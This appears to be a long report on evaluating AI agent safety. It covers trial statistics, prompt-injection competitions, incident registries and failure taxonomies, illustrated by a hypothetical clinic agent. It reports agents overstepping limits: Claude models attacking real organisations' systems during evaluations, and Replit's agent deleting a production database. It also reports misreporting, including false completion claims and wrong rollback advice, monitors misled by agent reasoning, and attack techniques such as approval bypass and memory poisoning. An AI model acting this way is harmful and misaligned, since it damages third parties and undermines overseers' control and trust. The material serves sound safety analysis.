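Jia and colleagues then examined 170 unsafe runs. For each, they identified what triggered the failure, the first unsafe step, the boundary the agent crossed and what it should have done instead. In 48 runs the main cause was poor reasoning about what the agent had authority to do. In another 40 the agent gave in to pressure, in 29 it misread the context, and in 26 it gave too little thought to the consequences. These causes are hard to separate (the permit agent arguably showed all four), but the other findings are easier to interpret. In 79 of the runs, the agent crossed a limit on its authority or skipped a confirmation. In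 93, the first unsafe step came within the first two turns.

Permissions can prevent many failures of authority. The clinic's agent can't send an order to the pharmacy, even under pressure, because it has no tool for that. Misreading is harder to prevent. When the researchers added a warning about staying within normal operations, most models behaved better, but it helped least with the group of failures that includes being misled by false context.

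Every scenario contains a trap, so 47.1% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary work. GPT-5.4 helped write the scenarios, built the tools, simulated the user and judged the results, so any blind spot it has could affect every stage. Three other models re-judged the runs and mostly agreed with it, but they judged the same scenarios, so their agreement doesn't rule out flaws in the scenarios themselves.

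### People who play attackers

Red-teamers often use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, an agent that sorts email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Older test sets such as InjecAgent don't require this concealment. Concealment matters at a clinic where the clinician relies on the agent's summary.

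Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate is much higher when measured per submission, because participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

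Even the lowest rate gives limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also reuse successful strategies, and the researchers found some that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the average includes attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker with more time could do better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers an earlier competition with 22 models, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), new rounds in the same series as the 2026 competition continued through August.

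*Agents of Chaos* describes a more open-ended exercise, in which six agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to group chats and broad control over their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could talk to it too. This revealed problems that a trial with one user can't show, such as agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners or accepted an impostor as the owner. One agent tried to protect a secret in its email. It had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. The paper also describes failed attempts to make agents misbehave, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

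The clinic could copy this exercise on a small scale by letting a receptionist, a nurse and someone posing as a relative send the agent requests for a few days. The staff might find that the agent treats a relative's note as if a clinician had written it, though they wouldn't get a failure rate.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that an agent has the same probability *p* of failing on every run, and that the runs are independent. The probability that it completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

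(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such test series would show no failures.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
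| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The approximation doesn't work for very few runs, so the first two rows use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 runs, testers need 300,000 runs (3 ÷ 0.00001) without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 474,000 runs in total. A clinic that sees 5,000 newly discharged patients a year would take 60 years to collect 300,000 cases.

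Automated tests are faster, but the runs have to be independent. An agent that always misreads a certain hospital's abbreviation for "weekly" will pass any number of runs on patients from other hospitals. Ten runs on each of 30 patients provide less evidence than one run on each of 300. Shang and colleagues allowed for this in *AURA-Eval* by grouping the variations of each original record when they calculated margins of error.

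Testers can keep the number of runs manageable by planting hazards. Suppose that in 1 case out of 1,000, the hospital's list omits a medicine the patient still needs, and testers put this omission into every run. To show that the omission leads to a wrong stop order for fewer than 1 in 100,000 patients, they only need to show that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100 of the planted cases. That takes about 300 runs without a failure. The result depends on the accuracy of the 1 in 1,000 figure, and it doesn't cover other causes of wrong stop orders.

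### What can make a trial misleading

The 3/*n* bound accounts only for sampling error. Even a million clean runs would prove little if the test environment left out the conditions that cause failures in real use. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on real software, much of which didn't work properly. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the researchers had to install missing programs by hand. Simulated tools are usually more reliable, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their environments don't fully reproduce unreliable tools or ambiguous situations. A simulated ordering system at the clinic might accept every draft immediately, whereas the real one sometimes freezes, and an agent that retries could leave a duplicate order.

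Automated judges can also be wrong. When Jia and colleagues had people label 160 runs, individual labels matched the judge's 78% of the time. The people agreed with each other on only 80% of the runs, so some of the disagreement reflects unclear cases. In *AURA-Eval*, automated judges matched the human verdict on whether an action was safe in 79% of cases, although people agreed with each other more often. Such judges may be good enough to compare a model that fails half the time with one that fails a tenth of the time, but they are too unreliable for rare failures. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of good runs and the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 false alarms and 10 real failures.

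Cartagena and Teixeira avoided this problem by using fixed rules to recognise forbidden tool calls. The clinic could do the same for the epilepsy tablets, but clinicians would have to judge whether a dose change was sensible.

Many trials are also too short. *AURA-Eval* measures only the next step. Jia and colleagues reran 180 of their scenarios with a limit of ten turns instead of four, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. Most of the additional failures were in scenarios about long tasks, where small errors build up. In those scenarios, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

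A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. People usually worry that it will behave better than it would in real use, but in 2026 models caused real damage while treating the real internet, in their written reasoning, as part of an exercise.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model reads a fictional story and has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner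 that built the exercises. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a longer assessment.

In the case that most concerned the company, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

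In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had received false information. By September it had changed its view, and it now regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness.

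Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, it continued to engage with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

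In one run, an unreleased research model stopped by itself when it identified its target as real. In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models respond more appropriately. But when the researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time, so the first run was atypical.

The average failure rate was also a poor predictor of failure in specific situations. The July review found the problem in six of 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500. But these failures arose in an unusual situation, when a route to the internet was open and the model was struggling to solve the exercise as intended. When Anthropic later simulated an exercise that the model could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

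These percentages are hard to interpret because the environment was simulated, and in every run in which a model did serious harm, its reasoning had described the systems or the people in them as fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The results do not show that Opus 5 would attack a real company a third of the time, but dismissing them would be a mistake because Mythos 5 had reasoned in the same way on the real internet.

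Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The length of the runs may also have mattered, because they lasted 10 to 34 hours and Opus 4.7 didn't find the real company until after its 1,800th action. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, because an agent's explanations can mislead a monitor that reads them, just as they can mislead a clinician. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

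### Would a hazard analysis of the test have found the error?

A hazard analysis that covered the test as well as the model would probably have identified the danger. In an STPA, one loss would be damage to somebody else's computers. The corresponding hazard is a state in which a model instructed to attack can reach systems outside the exercise, so the test network must have no route out. The control structure would show two organisations, and an analyst would have to ask which of them ensures that the network is isolated. The guide word "Assumed" leads to the same question, because the prompt's statement that there was no internet access was an assumption nobody had verified. Testers could have checked it by trying to open an outside web page from each machine.

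Some of the other weaknesses were just as foreseeable. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to stop didn't work. It tried to stop seven more times, then broke into a third party's machine. A command that doesn't get through is a standard type of loss scenario in STPA.

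Analysts are much less likely to have predicted that a model would treat the year 2026 as proof of a simulation, or that a security company's scanner would run the malicious package. But they wouldn't have needed to, because cutting off internet access would have prevented these incidents whatever the models' reasoning.

It is easy to be confident about this in hindsight. Anthropic observes that an exercise with only fictional targets can look low-risk, so a team might have listed the hazard but given it a low score. Two other incidents show that checking for an open connection isn't always enough. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which no connection check would have revealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers deliberately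 gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Analysts would have needed to plan for live monitoring in the first case and for limits on the model's online actions in the second.

The clinic's trial has a similar hazard. Testers playing the clinician will approve some of the agent's drafts, and approved orders normally go to the pharmacy. Before the first run, someone should approve an order for an invented patient and phone the pharmacy to check that it hasn't arrived.

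## Incident records from agents in use

Incident records can reveal conditions that testers left out of their trials, but many failures are never recorded. Someone has to notice the failure, attribute it to the agent and report it, and then the people who keep the records have to accept and classify the report.

### How failures drop out

Suppose the clinic's agent drafts a stop order for the epilepsy tablets, the clinician approves it, and the patient has a seizure at home three weeks later. The clinic may never hear about the seizure. A doctor who treats her may assume she forgot her tablets. If the clinic does trace the seizure to the stop order, it may blame the clinician who approved it. If the staff of a public database hear of the case, they may need a source that anyone can check, and the patient's privacy could rule that out.

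Automatic monitoring helps people notice failures, but it misses some. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure can't include failures that neither people nor monitors caught. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 499 public incidents, points out that incident databases focus on single events, so harms that build up slowly rarely appear in them. For example, if the clinic's staff gradually stopped checking the original lists, there would be no single event to report.

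Classifying the AI's role in an incident often takes judgment. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues recorded whether the agent acted (380 records), the AI was the target (69), a person acted on the AI's output (36), or the source only drew a response from the AI (2). They marked this label as debatable in 113 of the 487 records. The stop order would also be borderline, because the agent drafted it and a person approved it.

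Whether anyone reports a failure depends on who knows about it and what they stand to gain. Li and colleagues suspect that databases contain too many sensational or familiar cases, such as deepfakes, and too few problems that companies find while developing their products. Employees who use AI without permission also have a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes.

Classification can make the evidence look firmer than it is. When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst. In one case a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and they coded the decision as wrong and seriously harmful, although nobody had established that. They also found that most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI, whereas an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents found that most harmed the user. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between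 generative AI and older systems, but differences in how the two teams chose and coded incidents could also have contributed.

### The Replit deletion

Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze, and the incident became public because the user, Jason Lemkin, was posting about it as it happened. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

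The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the project back to an earlier state. He recovered it manually. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that includes "any database changes", so the agent's advice could have made the loss permanent.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned no data. According to Tom's Hardware, it also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. These answers are weak evidence of the cause because a language model can give a plausible but false account of its own behaviour, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

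Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said that this should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These fixes suggest that the agent had access to the live database and that the freeze was only an instruction that no software enforced.

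This failure easily made it into incident records, where others don't, because Lemkin was watching the agent, had an audience, and got public confirmation from Replit's chief executive. A hobbyist who lost a small database in the same way might have sent Replit a complaint that nobody else ever saw.

The database entry for this event omits some of the detail. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists it as Incident 1152, with a headline about the "Loss of Production Data". Kumar and colleagues reasonably count it as realised harm, since Lemkin did lose the data for a time. But someone who only counts entries would give it the same weight as a permanent loss. Kumar and colleagues considered recording whether the damage was reversible but found that too few sources covered it.

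### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company adopted these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

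In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending remote workers far more requests than normal. The workers fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

A trial of one car at one dark light would probably have missed this failure, because it is sensible for a car to wait a few seconds for help. The trouble came from the queue that all the cars shared. The clinic's agent could cause a similar backlog. If a fault at the hospital left every discharge list incomplete, the agent would correctly mark the gaps as questions, and the clinician would receive hundreds of them in one afternoon. Tests with one patient at a time would show only that the agent asks for help when it should.

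Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that a Waymo representative at a hearing on 9 January refused to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car was classed as unable to proceed without help. In more than 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

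These figures are easy to misuse. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority appears to have confused stops with cars when it wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", which is nearly twice as many as were in the area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) uses the correct unit, reporting nearly 1,600 stoppages.

It would also be wrong to calculate a failure rate by dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 or more dark lights that Waymo's cars crossed successfully that day. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the 7,000 excludes unsuccessful attempts. Waymo adds that telling whether a car needed the help it received sometimes requires an expert to review the stop.

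Waymo had the best count of the stops, but the city knew more about the harm they caused. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move and declines to speculate about other effects on those workers. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. It also counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually.

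At a city hearing in March, Waymo still wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote worker. An analyst would need that ratio to judge how large a power cut it would take to overwhelm the service again. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify its cars of a regional power cut, so that they don't have to send a request at every dark traffic light.

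The event had limited influence on the next official decision. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. A San Diego transit agency cited the power cut when it objected to Waymo's expansion. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the CPUC approved the expansion and rejected the objection, partly because another state agency decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads. Even a well-documented incident may have little effect if the evidence goes to an agency that can't act on it.

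### What companies must report

Sidhu and colleagues compare several laws, which differ on whether a failure has to cause harm before anyone must report it. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

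California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report some incidents even if no one has been harmed. For example, they must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of a reportable incident.

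A definition that depends on harm would treat two identical mistakes by the clinic's agent differently. The event could meet the EU definition if the stop order led to a severe seizure, but not if the clinician noticed the mistake and rejected the order. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries record near misses systematically, and that no widely used system does this for AI. The clinic can start its own record, because every draft order that a clinician rejects or corrects is a possible near miss. It also knows how many drafts the agent wrote, so it can calculate the rate of possible near misses.

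People also disagree about what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across separate deployments of the same model. The San Francisco power cut could reasonably be counted as one incident, 829 or 1,593. Kumar and colleagues would give the whole event one record, as they would a single deleted database.

The duration of an incident is also unclear. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for start and end dates but does not define them. In San Francisco, traffic lights started to fail at noon, requests surged at 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the period it analysed ran until 11 p.m. The incident could have lasted 55 minutes, counted from the surge to the suspension, or 11 hours, counted from the first failures to the end of the analysed period.

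### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

Kumar and colleagues built the registry in September 2026 from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record has a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads that had no retrievable source.

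One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second checked every record. The second reviewer could see the first person's labels, so the check could catch mistakes but couldn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

The table shows how the events became public and how many caused realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered the consequences.

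| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Well over half of the records concern disclosed weaknesses or demonstrations. These show that harm is possible, but few of them caused any. One exception was a demonstration in which an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part.

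#### Why the harm shares are not failure rates

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This percentage does not measure how often agents fail, because there is no count of how much they were used. It also does not measure how often failures cause harm, because nobody knows how many failures went unpublished.

The share of records involving realised harm depends heavily on who publishes. If researchers released 100 more harmless demonstrations, it would fall from 38% to 31%, even if agents were no safer. The same effect appears among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% of which involve realised harm. A single research website supplied 75 of these records, none with realised harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

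The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Among the 336 records, 8% of those about systems that need a person's approval describe realised harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Only two of the 25 records about approval-based systems describe an attack in real use or a failure without an attacker, and both involved harm. Nearly all the others are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely cause harm whatever the type of system. So the clinic can't use these figures to estimate how much its clinician's approval reduces the risk.

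The registry also contains little information about other safeguards. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't indicate whether a safeguard held, and Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report safeguards that hold. They could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any record. News coverage is more informative about what people did after an incident. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) extracted an explicit response from 6,893 of 9,705 articles about AI incidents, but a company's announcement of a fix is not evidence that the fix worked.

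#### Failures without an attacker

The 92 failures that involved no adversary matter most for an agent like the clinic's, which will spend most of its time on ordinary work. They include destructive commands, material that an agent published without being told to, and machines that lost control of their movements. The Replit deletion is one of the 92.

A comparison of the registry's tables shows that 44 of its 92 incidents involve physical machines that don't use generative AI. A generative AI system itself acted in only 38, and 34 of those caused actual harm. That is a small sample for judging which forms of failure are typical.

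The high proportion with realised harm, 87 of 92, is probably due more to which failures get publicised than to how dangerous the agents are. Security researchers publish weaknesses that haven't hurt anyone because finding them is their job. When an agent makes a harmless mistake during ordinary work, someone usually corrects it without publicising it.

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to check what InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, leaves out. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the data a tool returns, so none of the cases can reveal a failure that occurs without an attacker.

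The researchers also matched the cases to the registry's 12 system surfaces, the kinds of system or component involved in an event. The cases covered three of these, with 434 resembling office assistants, another 434 browser agents, and 186 coding agents. This result depends on how the researchers matched InjecAgent's tools to real products, since all the tests run in the same generic software. The finding about attackers is firmer because it follows directly from the design of the tests.

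InjecAgent was designed to test hidden instructions, so it would be unfair to call the missing cases a defect, but a buyer might mistake a good result for general evidence of safety. To cover ordinary failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest that testers vary the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and the ways to recover from a mistake. At the clinic, testers could give the agent twice the usual number of patients, or make the drug reference unavailable halfway through a case.

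Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence which events they collected and how they coded them. Such a company also stands to gain from evidence that existing tests have gaps. Readers can check the claim about InjecAgent against the tests themselves, but finding out whether the registry missed certain kinds of event would take much more work. The researchers plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet running when they completed the collection.

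### Ordinary faults in open-source projects

Developers report most software failures to the project concerned, where somebody fixes the code, and these failures never reach a newspaper or an incident database. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied such reports in 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents. They collected 13,602 resolved issues and accepted code changes, then examined a random sample of 385 by hand.

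The researchers sorted the faults into 34 types, most of which would be familiar to any programmer. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the data another expected. In one project, the program crashed because a function returned nothing when the next step required a pair of values. The next most common, at 21.9%, was a change in other software that the project relied on. Only 24 of the 352 symptoms the researchers counted involved agents behaving strangely, for example by repeating steps or ignoring their assigned role.

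That low number doesn't show that agents usually behave well. The researchers studied only resolved reports and treated problems nobody could reproduce as noise. If an agent misreads a list once in 200 runs, the developer who investigates may not see the error again. The sample also contains 234 faults from frameworks, which developers use to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications. Staff at a clinic would notice different problems from the people who write the underlying software.

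Shah and colleagues also asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each type of fault was to their work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% of respondents said the list covered the faults they had encountered. The researchers recruited some respondents from the projects they had studied, so the survey supports the list less strongly than a survey of unconnected developers would have. Some respondents wanted more coverage of coordination failures between agents.

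The study is most useful as a reminder that an agent can fail even if its model makes no mistake. If the hospital renames the field for how often a patient takes a medicine, the clinic's software no longer recognises it and passes the agent a blank. The agent might reasonably conclude that the patient no longer takes the medicine. A simple check that rejects incomplete lists would prevent this error, which testing the model on correctly formatted lists would never reveal.

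Some faults also hide their effects. In one of the projects, the software failed to report errors that occurred when it deleted data. A similar fault in the clinic's ordering software could lose a draft while the log showed a successful tool call. The clinic could catch the fault by having the software reopen each saved draft and compare it with what the agent wrote.

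## Which classes of failure each approach misses

Researchers rarely compare a list of predicted agent failures with the failures that followed. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that lists of AI risks mostly describe systems in the abstract, and that people who test agents seldom connect their findings to them. Microsoft came close to such a comparison when it revised its list after a year of attacking real agents, as did two researchers at Case Western Reserve University who compared users' complaints about coding agents with the research on AI-written code.

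### Microsoft's list after a year of attacks

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team (Bryan and Severi) published a list of 27 failure modes. It classes ten as unique to agents, such as a malicious agent that takes the name of a trusted one. The other 17, including false statements and misread instructions, also affect other AI systems but matter more when the system can act. According to Microsoft, the team began with failures it had found by attacking the company's own agents, then consulted colleagues and outside developers. It also considered agents that nobody had built yet, so the list was largely a forecast, though partly based on observed failures.

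*AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Pete Bryan, who led the work, named four problems as more immediate than the rest. They were agent compromise, in which an attacker takes over an agent's instructions; indirect prompt injection; bypass of human approval; and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory.

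Microsoft revised the list in June 2026, after a year of red-team exercises against agents in use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* confirms that three of Bryan's four problems caused trouble. The red-teamers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. Indirect prompt injection was their most reliable way into a system, and they often used it to poison an agent's memory. Microsoft gives no separate result for the fourth problem, agent compromise.

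This is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because the same team set the priorities and ran the attacks, and testers tend to look for what already worries them. Microsoft describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high" and doesn't give the number of attempts. It also says the exercises disproved some of the 2025 predictions but doesn't say which, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms.

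The 2025 list correctly included approval as a weak point, but its account of how approval would fail was less complete. Bryan and Severi's example is an attacker who floods a user with requests until the user approves one without reading it. The red-teamers used this kind of approval fatigue, but they also manipulated agents that decide for themselves when to ask for approval, and they split harmful actions into small steps, none of which seemed to need review. In several exercises, nobody had to click anything after the agent had started. The 2025 definition covers all of this because it includes any flaw in the logic or in the person, but a designer who had prepared only for fatigue would have left the other two routes open.

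#### New classes and finer divisions

Microsoft added seven failure modes in 2026, including one concerning the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has become the standard way to connect models to outside tools.

| Added in 2026 | How it works | Closest entry in 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin or tool from outside contains written instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Tool compromise | New class |
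| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal | Agent compromise | Finer division |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent exaggerates its permissions, and another agent believes it | Agent impersonation | Finer division |
| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Text or images on a screen contain instructions that people don't notice | Indirect prompt injection | New class |
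| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a long session biases later decisions | Memory poisoning | New class |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server overrides the instructions of trusted ones | Tool compromise | Finer division |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | None | Known problem, now more serious |

Whether an addition is a new class of failure is a matter of judgment. This report counts it as new if the safeguards against the old entry wouldn't stop it. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* suggests this test by separating an agent that drifts from its goal by itself from one that somebody redirects, because the two need different safeguards.

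A filter that searches documents for hidden instructions can't read an image, so the visual attack counts as new, even though Bryan and Severi had warned about instructions in any data an agent takes in. Session contamination also counts as new because each step looks harmless, so a check of individual messages would pass them all. In a supply chain attack, the harmful part can be a tool's written description, which engineers would miss if they inspected only the tool's code.

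Trust escalation was not an entirely new concern in 2026. Bryan and Severi had already recommended giving every agent its own identity and permissions, and the 2026 remedy is a stronger version of that. Capability disclosure was familiar from chatbots, where a leaked prompt mostly embarrasses the company. The 2025 team left out chatbot failures unless agents added something to them, so it may have considered this one and underrated it. In 2026, many of the most damaging attacks depended on details that the red-teamers had obtained, often just by asking the agent.

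All seven additions involve an attacker, as one would expect from a year of red-teaming. The revision therefore can't show which failures in ordinary work the 2025 list missed.

### Coding agents and the research on them

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied failures that happened when developers simply asked for help. They started with 16,586 reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Language models narrowed these to 789, and three people confirmed 547 as safety failures. They also collected 185 papers on how AI-written code can go wrong, most of them from a search of 68,816 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They sorted both collections into 33 types of failure.

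| Type of failure | Incidents (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation: the agent breaks an explicit instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operation: it permanently deletes code, data or files without permission | 134 | 0 |
| Authorization bypass: it gets around limits on what it may access | 100 | 0 |
| Deception: it claims to have done something without evidence of having done it | 86 | 0 |
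| Package hallucination: its code relies on a software library that doesn't exist | 1 | 6 |

An incident can belong to several types. "Deception" describes the agent's output and implies nothing about intent.

A research literature is a poor substitute for a hazard analysis. An analyst is supposed to go through every part of a system, whereas researchers choose questions that are new, measurable and likely to interest other researchers. For example, an engineer would note on a hazard worksheet that a program with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones, even though this is too obvious to be the subject of a research paper.

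The search also excluded relevant work, because Al Hasan and Biswas kept only papers that were mainly about code generation. The experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which agents deleted files to free disk space, would probably not have qualified. Many papers from those years also deal with tools that only suggested code, which could refer to a library that doesn't exist but couldn't run the commands to delete a database.

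Package hallucination, in which a model invents the name of a software library, seems to be easy to find in trials but often missing from incident records. One of the six papers tested 16 models on 576,000 code samples and found more than 205,000 different invented names, yet there is only one recorded incident. Such code usually fails as soon as someone tries to install the library, so a developer would fix it without reporting a safety problem.

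The incident counts come from public reports, which over-represent visible and serious failures. Many of the reports concern Claude Code because it is popular and its users actively report problems. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that the two columns can't be compared as frequencies. Their study shows that published research on AI-written code paid little attention to what users later complained about most, but it doesn't establish whether a hazard analysis would have missed the same failures.

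### Ten classes compared

Each verdict in the table is about whether an approach, used by competent people, tends to reveal that a class of failure exists. The verdicts don't cover how well the approach estimates how often those failures occur.

| Class of failure | Advance analysis | Trials | Incident records | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted or mistimed steps | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Data, mostly from hospitals |
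| Late intervention | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | Mostly reasoning |
| Slow drift of safeguards | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Reasoning |
| Approval fatigue | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Data on attacks, reasoning on ordinary work |
| Broken instructions in ordinary use | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Data |
| False completion reports | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Data |
| Unforeseen tool combinations | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Some data |
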